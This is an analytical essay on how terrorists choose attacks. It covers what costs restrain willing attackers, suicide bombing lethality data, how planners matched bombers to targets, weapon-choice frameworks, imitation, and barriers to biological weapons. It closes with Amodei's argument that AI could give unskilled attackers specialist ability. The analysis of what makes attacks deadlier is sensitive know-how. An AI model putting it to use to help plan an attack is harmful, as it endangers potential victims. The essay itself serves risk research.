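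### The costs that death does not cover

Someone who is ready to die has accepted some of these costs but not necessarily the rest:

| Cost to the attacker | Does readiness to die cover it? | Does it rise with severity? |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Yes | No |
| Prison after the attack | Mostly | No, once the sentence is the maximum |
| Money | No | Usually |
| Months or years of preparation | No | Usually |
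| Isolation and secrecy | No | Usually, since they last as long as the preparation |
| Arrest before the attack | No | Usually, since long plans give police more time |
| Harm to family, comrades or cause | No | Often |

The last column is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and it has exceptions. The cost of an attack with simple weapons hardly depends on its severity. After the same few days of preparation, one man may kill dozens of people and another may kill nobody. Costs rise when attackers, like Aum Shinrikyo, want to do something that one person with a common weapon could not.

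For a willing attacker, arrest beforehand may be worse than death in the attack, because he goes to prison without having harmed anyone. Suppose he needs t months to prepare and the police have a chance r of discovering him in each month. His chance of getting as far as the attack is s = (1 − r)^t. Let D be the cost to him of dying or going to prison for the attack, J the cost of arrest beforehand, and m the hardship of each month of preparation. His expected cost is

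c(a) = s·D + (1 − s)·(J + m/r).

The term with m multiplies m by the expected number of months he spends preparing before he attacks or the police arrest him, which is (1 − s)/r. Readiness to die makes D zero but does not change J, m or r. With invented values of r = 2 per cent, m = 1 and J = 50, a three-month plan costs him about 6 and a three-year plan about 52. His chance of reaching the attack falls from 94 per cent with the shorter plan to 48 per cent with the longer one.

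How much this restrains him depends on what he wants. A harm maximiser measures costs in deaths, so a cost of 52 rules out a three-year plan expected to kill 40 people, but not one expected to kill 5,000. Rising costs mainly hold back people who place a moderate value on killing, or who think a very large attack is unlikely to work.

Organisations can offset some of these drawbacks for a recruit. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who describes how Hamas and other Palestinian groups gave bombers' families monthly stipends, lump sums and prestige. A lone actor's family gets none of this, and probably faces more shame and attention the more people he kills.

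### Three standards of rationality

In 2006 the economist Bryan Caplan divided the question of whether terrorists are rational into three: whether they respond to incentives, whether they are narrowly self-interested, and whether they have rational expectations, meaning that their estimates are right on average even when single estimates are wrong. He asked each question separately about sympathisers, active terrorists and suicide attackers. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, in *In the Opponent's Shoes*, use his scheme to suggest how risk analysts should model attackers.

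All three groups respond to incentives. According to the research that Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller review, terrorists use riskier tactics only if those are more effective, and they quickly switch targets when security tightens at their first choice. Suicide attacks occur mostly when there is no other viable option. People who run enormous risks, or order others to run them, evidently still count risk against an attack. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller propose predicting choices by the rule that an attacker prefers one attack to another if it is more effective and no riskier. But this rule can't predict the choice when the more effective attack is also riskier, as is usually the case when choosing between a small attack and a large one.

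Sympathisers also meet the standard of narrow self-interest, since they give up little by cheering. Active terrorists and suicide attackers give up far too much to meet it. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller therefore suggest that models should give the attacker's cause more weight than his life. They rely on interviews by the psychologist Ariel Merari and colleagues with Palestinians who had failed to complete suicide attacks and said they had acted for the cause, not for the benefits to their families. In such a model, the attacker's death counts for little, but any damage to his cause counts for more.

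Suicide attackers do worst on rational expectations. Caplan explains unfounded beliefs by what he calls rational irrationality, in which people hold beliefs that give them meaning or identity while doing so causes them little harm, and correct those beliefs when keeping them would cause much more harm. That would explain why so few believers in a martyr's reward act on the belief. Suicide attackers are the exceptions, because some would rather die than reconsider. Such a person may even see death as a gain, making D in the formula negative, but the gain is the same for a small attack as for a large one.

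Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller also count benefits to attackers that most models omit. Active terrorists can act out their anger and enjoy the company of their group, while suicide attackers get attention and the status of a martyr. Emotions affect judgement too. Angry people tend to be optimistic and willing to gamble, while frightened people tend to be pessimistic and cautious. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller expect anger to dominate while terrorists plan an attack and fear to dominate while they carry it out.

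Strong emotion also makes people impatient. If an attacker cares half as much about an outcome for each year it is delayed, an attack three years away would have to promise eight times the harm to compete with one now. Anger may therefore draw people to large gambles while making them unwilling to do the preparation that large attacks need.

It is unclear how well any of this describes real attackers. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller call many of their suggestions tentative and their evidence mainly indirect. They had to rely on research about decision-makers in general to suggest how attackers' estimates of success might be biased. They also leave open whether a psychologically realistic model would predict attacks better than one that assumes fully rational attackers.

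### How rare patient attackers are

Branwen thinks hardly anyone is willing to make the sacrifices, besides dying, that a more destructive attack requires. In an appendix to *Terrorism Is Not Effective* on "the absence of true fanatics", Branwen imagines a hundred people who hate one large company enough to devote years to destroying it, ignore the law and live on a dollar's worth of bulgur a day to save money. Branwen thinks they would easily succeed, but that such people seem to exist only in fiction. Many people say they want some institution destroyed, but they value ordinary comforts and their own lives more. Groups also spend much of their energy coordinating members who want different things.

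The argument correctly distinguishes wanting something from being willing to make the sacrifices it requires. It is weaker as evidence of how many fanatics exist, because someone who gives up after three years of plotting, or whom the police arrest in the second year, attracts much less notice than someone who succeeds. A lone attacker also does not need to find 99 others.

Ted Kaczynski is an obvious counterexample. He gave up a post in mathematics at Berkeley in 1969 and from 1971 lived in a Montana cabin without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he made 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. Few people have given up more years, comfort and company. But he took great care to avoid capture, so he had not accepted the heaviest penalty. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his manifesto, which someone trying to maximise harm would have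 had no reason to do. His restraint had limits, since one of his early bombs, on an airliner in 1979, could have killed everyone aboard, but nearly all the others targeted individuals or particular universities and businesses.

The end of his case also shows that a person can mind some losses much more than others. He tried to dismiss his lawyers because they wanted to argue that he was mentally ill. When the judge refused to let him represent himself, he pleaded guilty and accepted life in prison. He apparently found imprisonment easier to bear than a defence that would have discredited his ideas.

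Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, eight with a bomb in Oslo and 69 at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Branwen calls him "almost the exception that proves the rule" because he prepared for so long. According to Oslo District Court's *Verdict and Sentence in the Anders Breivik Trial* (2012), he acted "after several years of planning", and the judges saw his ability to plan undetected as a sign of how dangerous he remained.

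Times Higher Education reviewed a book by Cato Hemmingby and Tore Bjørgo that draws on 220 hours of classified interviews with Breivik. He always meant to act alone, and he began by making money through fraudulent online sales. By 2006 he was writing his 1,516-page manifesto. That autumn he gave up his apartment and moved back in with his mother, according to Famous Trials' *Defense Plea in the Anders Breivik Trial* (2012), and in May 2011 he moved to a rented farm.

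Killing more people would not have increased Breivik's legal penalty. The longest prison term available was 21 years, and the court wrote that ordinary sentencing would have given him all of it. It instead chose preventive detention, which judges can extend by five years at a time depending on how dangerous he still is. He also did not seem to regard prison as the end of his efforts. He surrendered to the police on the island and told the Oslo District Court that he would continue his political struggle from his cell.

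Yet accepting life in prison did not free Breivik from limits on his money, ability and time. He considered more than 65 targets, made concrete plans for about a third of them and attacked two, according to *Terrorist Target Selection*, which examines how funding, skills, manpower and outside events shaped his choices. Hemmingby writes in *The dynamics of a target selection process* that "even a ruthless terrorist" like Breivik acted under constraints, and that he had to keep changing his plans until the day of the attacks. Dropping a target does not prove that he chose a smaller attack, since attacks on some of the rejected targets might have killed fewer people.

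Branwen's claim is therefore right if it means that such people are rare, but not if it means that none exist. Patience is also a poor guide to an attack's severity. Kaczynski worked for 17 years and killed three people, while Breivik needed about five years to kill 77.

### How deadly suicide attacks are

Suicide attackers have certainly accepted death, so their record should show what happens when that cost no longer restrains anyone. Tin, Galehan and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide Bombing Terrorism*, compared suicide bombings with other bombings in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019:

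| | Suicide bombings | Other bombings |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,416 | 76,801 |
| Deaths per attack | 9.66 | 1.09 |
| Injuries per attack | 19.77 | 3.20 |
| Share of all deaths from bombings | 39% | 61% |

The database counts dead attackers as well as victims, so if each attack had one bomber, the average suicide bombing killed between eight and nine other people. *When Suicide Kills* (Alakoc 2017) attributes about 14 per cent of all terrorism deaths from 1970 to 2015 to suicide attacks, and 19 per cent of those from 2010 to 2015.

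The comparison overstates the effect of accepting death. An organisation that has a volunteer for a suicide attack is unlikely to send him to an empty building at night, whereas the other bombings include many attacks on property.

A group that uses a suicide attack also loses an attacker who might otherwise have attacked again. Lucas (2020), in *To Die or to Kill*, summarises a study by Joseph Mroszczyk of nearly 142,000 attacks from 1970 to 2014. Mroszczyk measured this loss with a "lethality ratio", the number of attackers killed divided by the total number of people killed. Suicide attacks killed more people on average than other attacks across regions, attack types and target types. But he concluded that they may be a "suboptimal" choice for a group's leaders, since other methods can produce similar results with smaller losses to the group. He also found that groups do not always act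 as if they want to kill the most people with the fewest losses, and suggested that the symbolism of suicide attacks may affect their decisions.

*Suicide Attacks Worldwide in 2021* (Mendelboim, Schweitzer and Raz, 2022) reports that the number of suicide attacks fell worldwide over the five years to 2021. We might expect them to have kept spreading if groups cared only about the number of deaths and lost nothing by using up volunteers, although changes in the wars where groups used them could also explain the fall. Some groups still use suicide attacks, and not only against the largest crowds. HSToday's *The Global Trajectory of Suicide Terrorism* describes two by the Pakistani Taliban in 2025, one on a military installation in March that killed 12 people and one on an army convoy in June that killed 13.

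### Which bombers organisations send where

Palestinian groups offer the best evidence of how organisations use willing attackers. The 151 suicide bombings they carried out between September 2000 and August 2005 made up 0.6 per cent of some 25,000 Palestinian attacks but caused about half of the Israeli deaths. *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) analyses 135 of these bombings, using Israeli security service reports on the 148 bombers. Their average age was 21, and 18 per cent had gone beyond high school, compared with 8 per cent of Palestinians generally.

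Benmelech and Berrebi expected organisations to assign their most able bombers to the most important targets. They used age and education as signs of ability, and classed a target as important if it was in a city of more than 50,000 people. Bombers killed 6.2 people on average in these cities and 1.4 elsewhere. Each additional year of age raised the probability of an attack in a large city by 4 percentage points. Education had no measurable effect on the size of the city attacked, but educated bombers were 14 percentage points less likely to attack a military target. Bombers killed 0.3 people on average at military targets and 5.0 at civilian ones.

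Older bombers also killed more people once they were there. In the main regression, which controls for the organisation and the type of attack among other things, the effect of attacking in a large city instead of a smaller place is

extra deaths = −10.5 + 0.57 × age.

For a 25-year-old this comes to 3.75 more deaths, and for an 18-year-old it is slightly below zero. Benmelech and Berrebi write that in a large city an educated bomber kills roughly four to six more people than an uneducated one, but their coefficients imply a difference of between one and two. The four to six deaths are how much the difference between educated and uneducated bombers rises in a large city, and in smaller places educated bombers killed fewer people than uneducated ones.

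Ability also affected whether the attack happened. Forty-two of the 148 bombers failed because the device did not work, they panicked or lost their nerve, or someone stopped them. Those who failed were 18.8 years old on average, compared with 22.0 for the others, and 7 per cent had gone beyond high school, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Each additional year of age was associated with a probability of failure 5 percentage points lower. Benmelech and Berrebi acknowledge that they cannot rule out another explanation, that organisations trusted older men more and gave them missions with a lower risk of capture.

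The deaths were very unequally distributed. The five deadliest bombers who attacked alone caused 113 of the 505 deaths in the sample. All five attacked in large cities, and three had gone to university. These cases are weak evidence about education because they were picked for their high death tolls, but they show how much an organisation could gain from using its most able volunteers well.

A working-paper version, *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (2007), explains why an able person might insist on an important target. People with better prospects give up more by dying, so they should agree to die only for a mission that offers more harm to the enemy or more honour for themselves. This partly supports the argument about willing attackers, since a person who can die only once has a reason to want a large return. But the data show only who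 attacked where, so they cannot distinguish a bomber's demand for a worthwhile target from a planner's decision to send a competent man.

The matching shows that planners treated able volunteers as scarce and mostly used them where they would kill more people, but not that planners maximised deaths. About a fifth of the bombers attacked military targets, where they killed hardly anyone. Planners may have valued such attacks for their symbolism, or had no better use for recruits who were likely to fail anywhere.

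### Lone actors and organisations

The person most ready to die is often a poor planner. The failed bombers whom Merari's team interviewed tended to be dependent and easily influenced, some had suicidal tendencies, and they coped badly with ordinary decisions. The organisers of suicide attacks were much better at planning. Benmelech and Berrebi found that failed bombers were younger and less educated than other bombers, so they are not typical of the whole group. Even so, an organisation can have a capable planner prepare an attack for someone willing to die.

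Within an organisation, the premise that a worse attack requires no greater sacrifice comes closest to being true for the recruit, who gives up his life whatever the death toll. But he usually does not choose the attack. Others find the money, select the target and run most of the risk of early discovery. The planner expects to survive. He loses a volunteer, and a larger attack exposes him and the group to a harsher response from the state and a greater loss of support. Recruits who are ready to die make more attacks possible, partly because nobody has to plan an escape, but they do not reduce what leaders stand to lose by ordering a massacre.

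A lone actor both chooses the attack and bears its burdens. If he considers only simple attacks, the cost premise is roughly true for him. He faces the same few days of preparation and the same death or sentence whether he kills one person or twenty, so these burdens give him little reason to prefer the smaller number. The premise fails for attacks that need years of work, because he has to supply the money, patience and secrecy himself, and a wish to die does not help him with any of them. Most of these burdens depend on how long the preparation takes. If it took weeks instead of years, he would face less hardship, isolation and risk of early arrest, and the cost premise would become more accurate for severe attacks too.

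## Knowledge, reliability and imitation in the choice of weapon

Quicker preparation would not help an attacker who does not know of a weapon or cannot make it work. The argument about willing attackers depends on the attacker knowing of deadlier attacks, being able to carry them out, and comparing them with the common ones before choosing. Evidence on how attackers pick weapons gives reasons to doubt all three.

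### One chance and an unreliable weapon

An attacker who expects to die gets one attempt. Suppose a weapon works one time in ten. A group that can afford 20 attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 per cent

of succeeding at least once, but a lone actor who dies in his first attempt has a chance of 10 per cent. The group can also learn from its failures.

Strictly speaking, this should not bother a harm maximiser, who cares only about expected harm and so accepts a nine in ten chance of killing nobody. It does matter to someone who would find failure humiliating. With p and v as in the first section's formula, and F for how much he minds going to prison, or dying, after a failed attack, the attack is worth

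p·v − (1 − p)·F.

Suppose an attacker values success with a deadly but unreliable weapon at 200 and success with an ordinary one at 20, and their chances of success are 10 and 80 per cent. If he doesn't mind failure, the deadlier weapon scores 20 and the ordinary one 16, so he chooses the deadlier one. If he counts failure as a loss of 30 (F = 30), the scores fall to −7 and 10. He then chooses the ordinary weapon because the deadlier one would probably fail, even though he still values success with it ten times as much.

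### What makes a weapon attractive

Reliability is one of nine properties that the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed in 2007 to explain which weapons terrorists choose. Their acronym, MURDEROUS, stands for multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies how violent groups adopt technology, similarly expects them to favour technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable. Only one property on Clarke and Newman's list, destructiveness, is about severity. Most of the others affect the chance of success or the effort, expense or risk to the attacker.

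Writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2026, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin use both lists to argue that terrorists adopt new communication technology early but mostly attack with whatever is cheap, easy and at hand. They also note that nobody has tested or validated either list. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala, in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed a decade of research and found much support for the general idea that opportunity shapes terrorism, but also gaps in data and methods that prevent a full test of MURDEROUS. Clarke and Newman's companion list for targets has had little testing either. ProtectUK's *The ‘EVIL DONE’ framework* describes a study that applied it to 184 British terrorism cases from 2015 to 2021. The 88 per cent of cases that related to Northern Ireland seemed undirected or random, which would be unexpected if the attackers had chosen targets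 using a list of criteria.

Another weakness is that neither list weights its properties. Nearly every weapon scores well on some of them, so an analyst can explain almost any choice afterwards. To predict a choice, the analyst would have to specify which properties matter more, and to which actors.

In *Choose Your Weapon*, Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017) tested a prediction of this kind about guns and bombs on more than 350 groups. Guns are more precise than bombs, and a group needs them to keep order among a population, but they expose the shooter to more danger. Koehler-Derrick and Milton therefore expected groups with few recruits to avoid guns. A group's goals and size both affected its choice, although militias and groups with transnational goals did not fit the theory. Size also limits how many kinds of weapon attackers can use, so a lone actor has to concentrate on a few, whatever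 his goals. Jackson and Frelinger observe in *Rifling Through Terrorists' Arsenal* that a varied arsenal requires many members who stay skilled with each weapon, and that the alternative is to concentrate on a few weapons that suit many purposes.

### When a riskier method looks better

In *Terrorist Choice*, Phillips and Pohl (2017) treat each method of attack as a gamble whose payoff is the number of deaths. They use two ideas from the study of decisions to examine when a terrorist would choose the riskier of two gambles.

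The first is *stochastic dominance*. One method dominates another if, for every number of deaths, it is at least as likely to kill that many people or more, and for some numbers it is more likely. Anyone who prefers more deaths to fewer would choose the dominant method, whatever their attitude to risk. A method has second-order dominance, a weaker version, if everyone who prefers more deaths and also dislikes risk would choose it over the other. Such a method never kills fewer people on average than the one it dominates. So a cautious attacker picks a method with a lower average death toll only when neither method dominates the other in this weaker sense.

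The second idea is *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with some reference point, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. They tend to play safe when they are choosing among gains, but gamble to avoid a loss. (They also give too much weight to small probabilities, which the following example leaves out.) For an outcome x and a reference point r, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates give a value of

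(x − r)^0.88 if x is at least r, and −2.25·(r − x)^0.88 if it is less.

In an invented example, an attacker chooses between a reliable method that always kills two people and a risky one that kills five half the time and nobody otherwise. The risky method kills 2.5 people on average, so a harm maximiser chooses it. An attacker who counts anything above one death as a gain values the reliable method at 1.0 and the risky one at 0.6, so he chooses the reliable one. An attacker who counts anything below four deaths as a failure values them at −4.1 and −3.3, and he chooses the risky method because the reliable one is certain to fall short of four.

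Phillips and Pohl applied both ideas to a RAND–MIPT database of mostly international attacks from 1968 to 2007 and to the Global Terrorism Database for 2000 to 2008. In the RAND–MIPT data, few methods dominated others. Assassinations killed 1.04 people on average and bombings 1.28, but the toll from bombings varied about four times as much. Under prospect theory, an attacker with a reference point of one or two deaths would prefer assassination, and one with a higher reference point would prefer bombing. For most other pairs of methods, the attacker would also switch to the riskier one at a reference point between two and four deaths.

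If attackers take their reference point from the last attack in the news, a very deadly attack could lead the next attacker to gamble. Rewards can also lead attackers to gamble. Bombings were more likely than assassinations to reach any given toll above about 2.5 deaths, so an attacker who gained nothing unless he reached such a toll would choose bombing even if he hated risk. Much the same is true of someone who wants to beat an earlier killer's death toll.

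This is a useful account of how a person who wants more deaths might still choose a less damaging method, but there is little evidence that terrorists think this way. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their numbers from volunteers' choices about money, and nobody can observe an attacker's reference point. Phillips and Pohl also used yearly averages, which vary much less than the tolls of single attacks. Their results for the Global Terrorism Database look clearer, since one method dominated all the others, but they give average tolls of up to 50 deaths per attack. That is far too high for any broad category of attack, since Tin and colleagues found about ten deaths per attack even for suicide bombings in the same database. Phillips and Pohl acknowledge that they left out plots that police foiled. Assassins usually want to kill one particular person, so the death toll is a poor measure of their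 success.

### How attackers describe their choices

Attackers' own accounts are more direct evidence. In *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk*, Gill, Marchment and colleagues searched more than 80 autobiographies by terrorists for the considerations that criminologists have found in ordinary offenders. The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research centre, drew eight lessons from the study.

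Many of the writers weighed risks against benefits. Michael Stone, a loyalist who attacked an Irish republican funeral in Belfast in 1988, usually wanted even odds of success. He thought the odds that day were at least 60 to 40 against him but went ahead because he hoped to kill the republican movement's leaders. He had earlier ruled out attacking a politician at home because the security was too good, and looked for a place where it was weaker. The writers cared more about how effective they thought security was than about whether it was present. An IRA member recalled that his unit regularly cancelled operations when a helicopter was overhead.

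Some attacks took six months to plan and others a few minutes. A second CREST guide, on terrorist decision-making, describes IRA members who attacked a lone British Army jeep because it happened to drive into their area, and a member of the Weather Underground, an American left-wing group, who suggested a target because he often passed it. Emotions also affected the choice. The writers remember sleepless nights, paranoia and premonitions of disaster, but getting away with earlier crimes made some of them more relaxed. Ann Hansen, a former anarchist, wrote that regularly committing small illegal acts had given her group confidence.

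One IRA member wrote that as surveillance and forensics improved, operations became less frequent but tended to become larger. His recollection suggests that better security does not always lead to smaller attacks. Fewer, larger operations make sense if every operation carries much the same risk of capture. Stigler's thief prefers a few large thefts to many small ones for the same reason.

These books are not a fair sample of attackers, because the people who wrote them survived, often belonged to organisations, and had reasons to present themselves as disciplined professionals. The books are good evidence that some terrorists compare their options, but not of how many do. The terrorists also compared a narrow range of options. CREST's eight lessons are about targets, security, feelings and experience, and none describes a terrorist comparing weapons by how many people each would kill.

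### Methods attackers have heard of

Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller call terrorists boundedly rational, meaning that they pursue their aims with limited information and limited ability to process it. Such a person considers only the few attacks that come to mind and may stop at the first that seems good enough. If only one potential attacker in 50 has heard of a method, at most one in 50 will choose it, even if it would suit all of them best.

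The weapons attackers think of depend partly on what is nearby. A War on the Rocks review of Cronin's book *Power to the People* reports that, of 1,291 bombings in the age of dynamite, the vast majority occurred within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This is consistent with attackers using what they can get, although factories and political violence may both have been concentrated in industrial regions.

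News coverage can also give people the idea of using a particular method. Cars and lorries had been common for decades before attacks with them became frequent in the 2010s. Miller and Hayward's *‘I did my bit’* (2019) treats these attacks as a wave of imitation. According to the University of Kent's summary of their research, the method spread through media coverage and online networks, and this contributed as much to the rise in attacks as terrorist propaganda or tighter security at prominent targets.

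The Tylenol murders of 1982 are a similar case. Someone poisoned painkillers in shops around Chicago and killed seven people. Others copied the crime, sometimes killing people, and manufacturers introduced tamper-resistant packaging. Shops had sold unsealed medicines for generations. Because poisoning is a very old idea, potential poisoners may have known that such a crime was possible and dismissed it until they saw it succeed and dominate the news, though the long delay suggests to some people that they hadn't thought of it.

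This difference affects what people should keep quiet about. If attackers lack only the idea, a novel or a government warning could supply it. If they lack confidence that a method works, it takes a successful attack to persuade them. In the first section's formula, the idea adds an option to the list, while a successful attack raises the attacker's estimate of p for an option that may already have been on it. Vehicle attacks and tampering both spread after real attacks, so we can't tell from them whether attackers had lacked the idea or the confidence.

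Copying is also a sensible shortcut for an attacker with no experience, but it makes him overconfident because the news concentrates on attacks that killed people. If five attempts in 100 succeed and only those five make headlines, an imitator will think the method is much more reliable than it is. Imitation also doesn't reliably lead to the deadliest weapon, because attackers copy famous attacks, and the Tylenol murders became famous with seven deaths.

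### Whether warnings draw attention to weapons

The best evidence that warnings can suggest a weapon is an April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. He wrote of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to produce. Pita and Gunaratna, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, think he may have had in mind the US defence secretary William Cohen, who had talked on television in 1997 about how many people a small amount of anthrax could kill.

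Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead a close colleague in private, so this is stronger evidence than a public boast. But it is one man's account of where he got an idea. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traces al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be true, since Tenet was writing about weapons of mass destruction in general and Zawahiri about biological ones. The group might also have come across biological weapons some other way within a few years.

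Drawing a group's attention to a weapon does not enable the group to make it. Al-Qaeda's programme had a tiny budget, and Zawahiri dismissed its first scientist because he could not obtain what he needed. The group might have killed more people if it had spent the same effort on ordinary weapons. Bleek found that Asahara reacted in the opposite way, suspecting that American warnings were a trick. Warnings probably influence which weapons some groups look into, but the al-Qaeda case is weak evidence that they increase deaths. Warnings would be more dangerous if the weapon they described were easy to use.

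### Why biological weapons are rare

Abi Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, asked biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience why biological attacks are so rare. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), she counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. One reason is that biological weapons work poorly for almost any practical purpose. An attacker cannot control when or where a virus spreads, or protect his own side without revealing the plan. Guns, bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, faster and more predictable.

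This explains why a group with territory, supporters or demands would avoid a contagious disease. It applies less to someone who wants everybody dead, because he has no side to protect and may welcome a spread he cannot control. The difficulty of the attack would be the main thing holding him back.

Hands-on skill is a large part of the difficulty of making biological weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that biologists learn by apprenticeship, as plumbers and surgeons do, and that written instructions leave out judgements that people acquire only by failing repeatedly under a mentor. She thinks this helps to explain Aum's failures with biological weapons. One reader who had worked with DNA replied that she had slightly exaggerated the skill required, and that Aum had been freakishly incompetent.

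Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, go further and call it a mistake to assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and cannot easily put into words. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs objects that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that someone could write down. It argues that experts do pass on some of their knowledge this way, but that each person also has skills that come only from years of practice.

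In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher Steph Batalis says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. She also points out that people who have the skills do not necessarily want to use them to make a weapon. Trials that give novices laboratory tasks, with and without AI help, test the effect of knowledge more directly.

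Access to laboratories is the third obstacle. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genetic material of viruses:

| | Matt Sharkey (RAND) | Michael Montague (Archimedes Network and Quantum Biology Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| People considered at first | About 100,000 in university biology | 400,000 to 700,000, including industry |
| Estimate of those capable | 6,000 to 10,000, or 1.5 to 3 times as many with the private sector | 40 to 70 |

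The experts disagreed about how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. Part of the gap between their estimates may also come from Montague's arithmetic. He assumed that one person in ten has the necessary knowledge, one laboratory in ten has the equipment, and one person in 100 has long, unsupervised access. He multiplied these shares to get one person in 10,000. Multiplying is right only if the three are unrelated, but people with the rarest knowledge probably tend to work in the best-equipped laboratories. If everyone with unsupervised access also had the knowledge and equipment, his method would give 4,000 to 7,000 people, close to Sharkey's figure for universities. The true overlap is probably somewhere between these two cases.

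Even the highest estimate, about 30,000 people, is less than one American in 10,000. Almost no one who might want to kill many people could realistically carry out such an attack. The people Olvera interviewed may overrate skills that took them years to learn, but their estimates would have to be too low by a very large factor for the means premise to be true of an ordinary attacker.

### The same weapon for different aims

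A harm maximiser who lacks skill has good reason to use an ordinary weapon. Suppose a simple weapon kills 10 people if two steps succeed, and a complex one kills 1,000 if ten steps succeed. If the attacker has an independent chance s of completing each step, the expected death tolls are 10·s² and 1,000·s^10 respectively. The complex weapon therefore has the higher expected toll only if s^8 is greater than 1/100, or s is above about 0.56.

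The table compares the harm maximiser with two actors from earlier sections. One is the attacker who values each further death less than the last (v = ln(1 + h)). The other is the group that loses support by killing too many people (v = 10·ln(1 + h) − h). All three actors know their own skill, and both weapons cost the same.

| Skill (s) | Expected deaths, simple weapon | Expected deaths, complex weapon | Harm maximiser chooses | Logarithmic attacker chooses | Group that needs support chooses |
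|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Simple | Simple | Simple |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 28 | Complex | Simple | Simple |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 349 | Complex | Complex | Simple |

When skill is low, all three choose the same weapon, so an observer who saw only the weapon and the death toll could not tell them apart. A harm maximiser who overestimates his skill would reveal his aim by attempting the complex weapon, but at a true skill of 0.5 he would fail 1,023 times in 1,024. The others have no reason to try it unless they are even more overconfident. Failed weapons programmes like Aum's are therefore better evidence of aims than successful knife attacks.

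The actors' choices diverge as their skill improves. When s rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the logarithmic attacker and the group that needs support keep the simple weapon, and their expected death tolls roughly double. The harm maximiser switches weapons, and his expected death toll rises about elevenfold.

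## How AI could change what attackers choose

An attacker who wanted more skill used to have to study for years, recruit a specialist or join an organisation that had one. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may offer a quicker way by explaining subjects to beginners, helping plan projects and suggesting what went wrong when a step fails. Whether this leads to deadlier attacks depends on what was holding attackers back, because extra skill doesn't give someone who never wanted to kill many people a reason to do so.

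### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could give people who want to kill the skill to do it on a large scale. Drawing on an article that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier, he says that large-scale destruction requires both ability and motive, and that few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers, while the disturbed loners who do want to kill lack the necessary skill and discipline. A powerful AI could give a loner the specialist's ability. Amodei worries less about a chatbot that recites facts than about one that guides a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months, as technical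 support staff help someone fix a computer.

Some invented numbers show why this could matter even if AI helped very few people. Suppose a country has 100 million adults. Of these, 10,000 have the skills for a biological attack that would kill many people, and 100 want to carry one out badly enough to work for it. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be

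100 × 10,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.01.

If skilled people were only a tenth as likely as everyone else to have the motive, the expected number of people with both the skill and the motive would be about 0.001. If AI then let one in 100 of the people with the motive do what a specialist can, that number would rise to about one, even though the other 99 still couldn't. The increase is so large because nearly everyone with the motive lacked the skill. But the expected number is also proportional to the number of people with the motive, which nobody has measured.

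Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that few people have both the skill and the motive to attack. Amodei replies that if an attack requires high ability, only people with high ability will succeed at it, even if most people with the motive lack that ability. He predicts that if attacks no longer required it, many less able people would carry them out, as they already do with crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings. His reply is a weaker explanation for the relatively educated suicide bombers whom Benmelech and Berrebi studied, because planners did the difficult work for them. But the planners may have preferred educated volunteers.

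In 2023 sceptics said that everything a chatbot could tell an attacker was already on Google. Amodei answers that a web search never provided the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models were giving information on some steps that a search could not. Sceptics then said that models could help with theory but not with the whole process. He replies that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Others point out that society can block biological attacks without involving AI, for example by screening orders for genetic material. He supports such measures but thinks they should supplement safeguards on AI models, not replace them.

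The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that bad actors might not use the ability AI gives them. Many are disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict. A biological attack could infect the attacker, does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at particular victims. Even with an AI's guidance, it might also take months of work, and most disturbed people lack the patience for that. Amodei accepts all this as possible but calls it "very flimsy protection", because motives can change, a rare motive needs to arise only once, and some ideological terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were.

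Yet he thinks attacks are unlikely to happen as soon as they become widely possible, because he expects the risk to build across millions of people over several years. This makes his argument hard to test, since both he and his critics would expect the first few years to be quiet.

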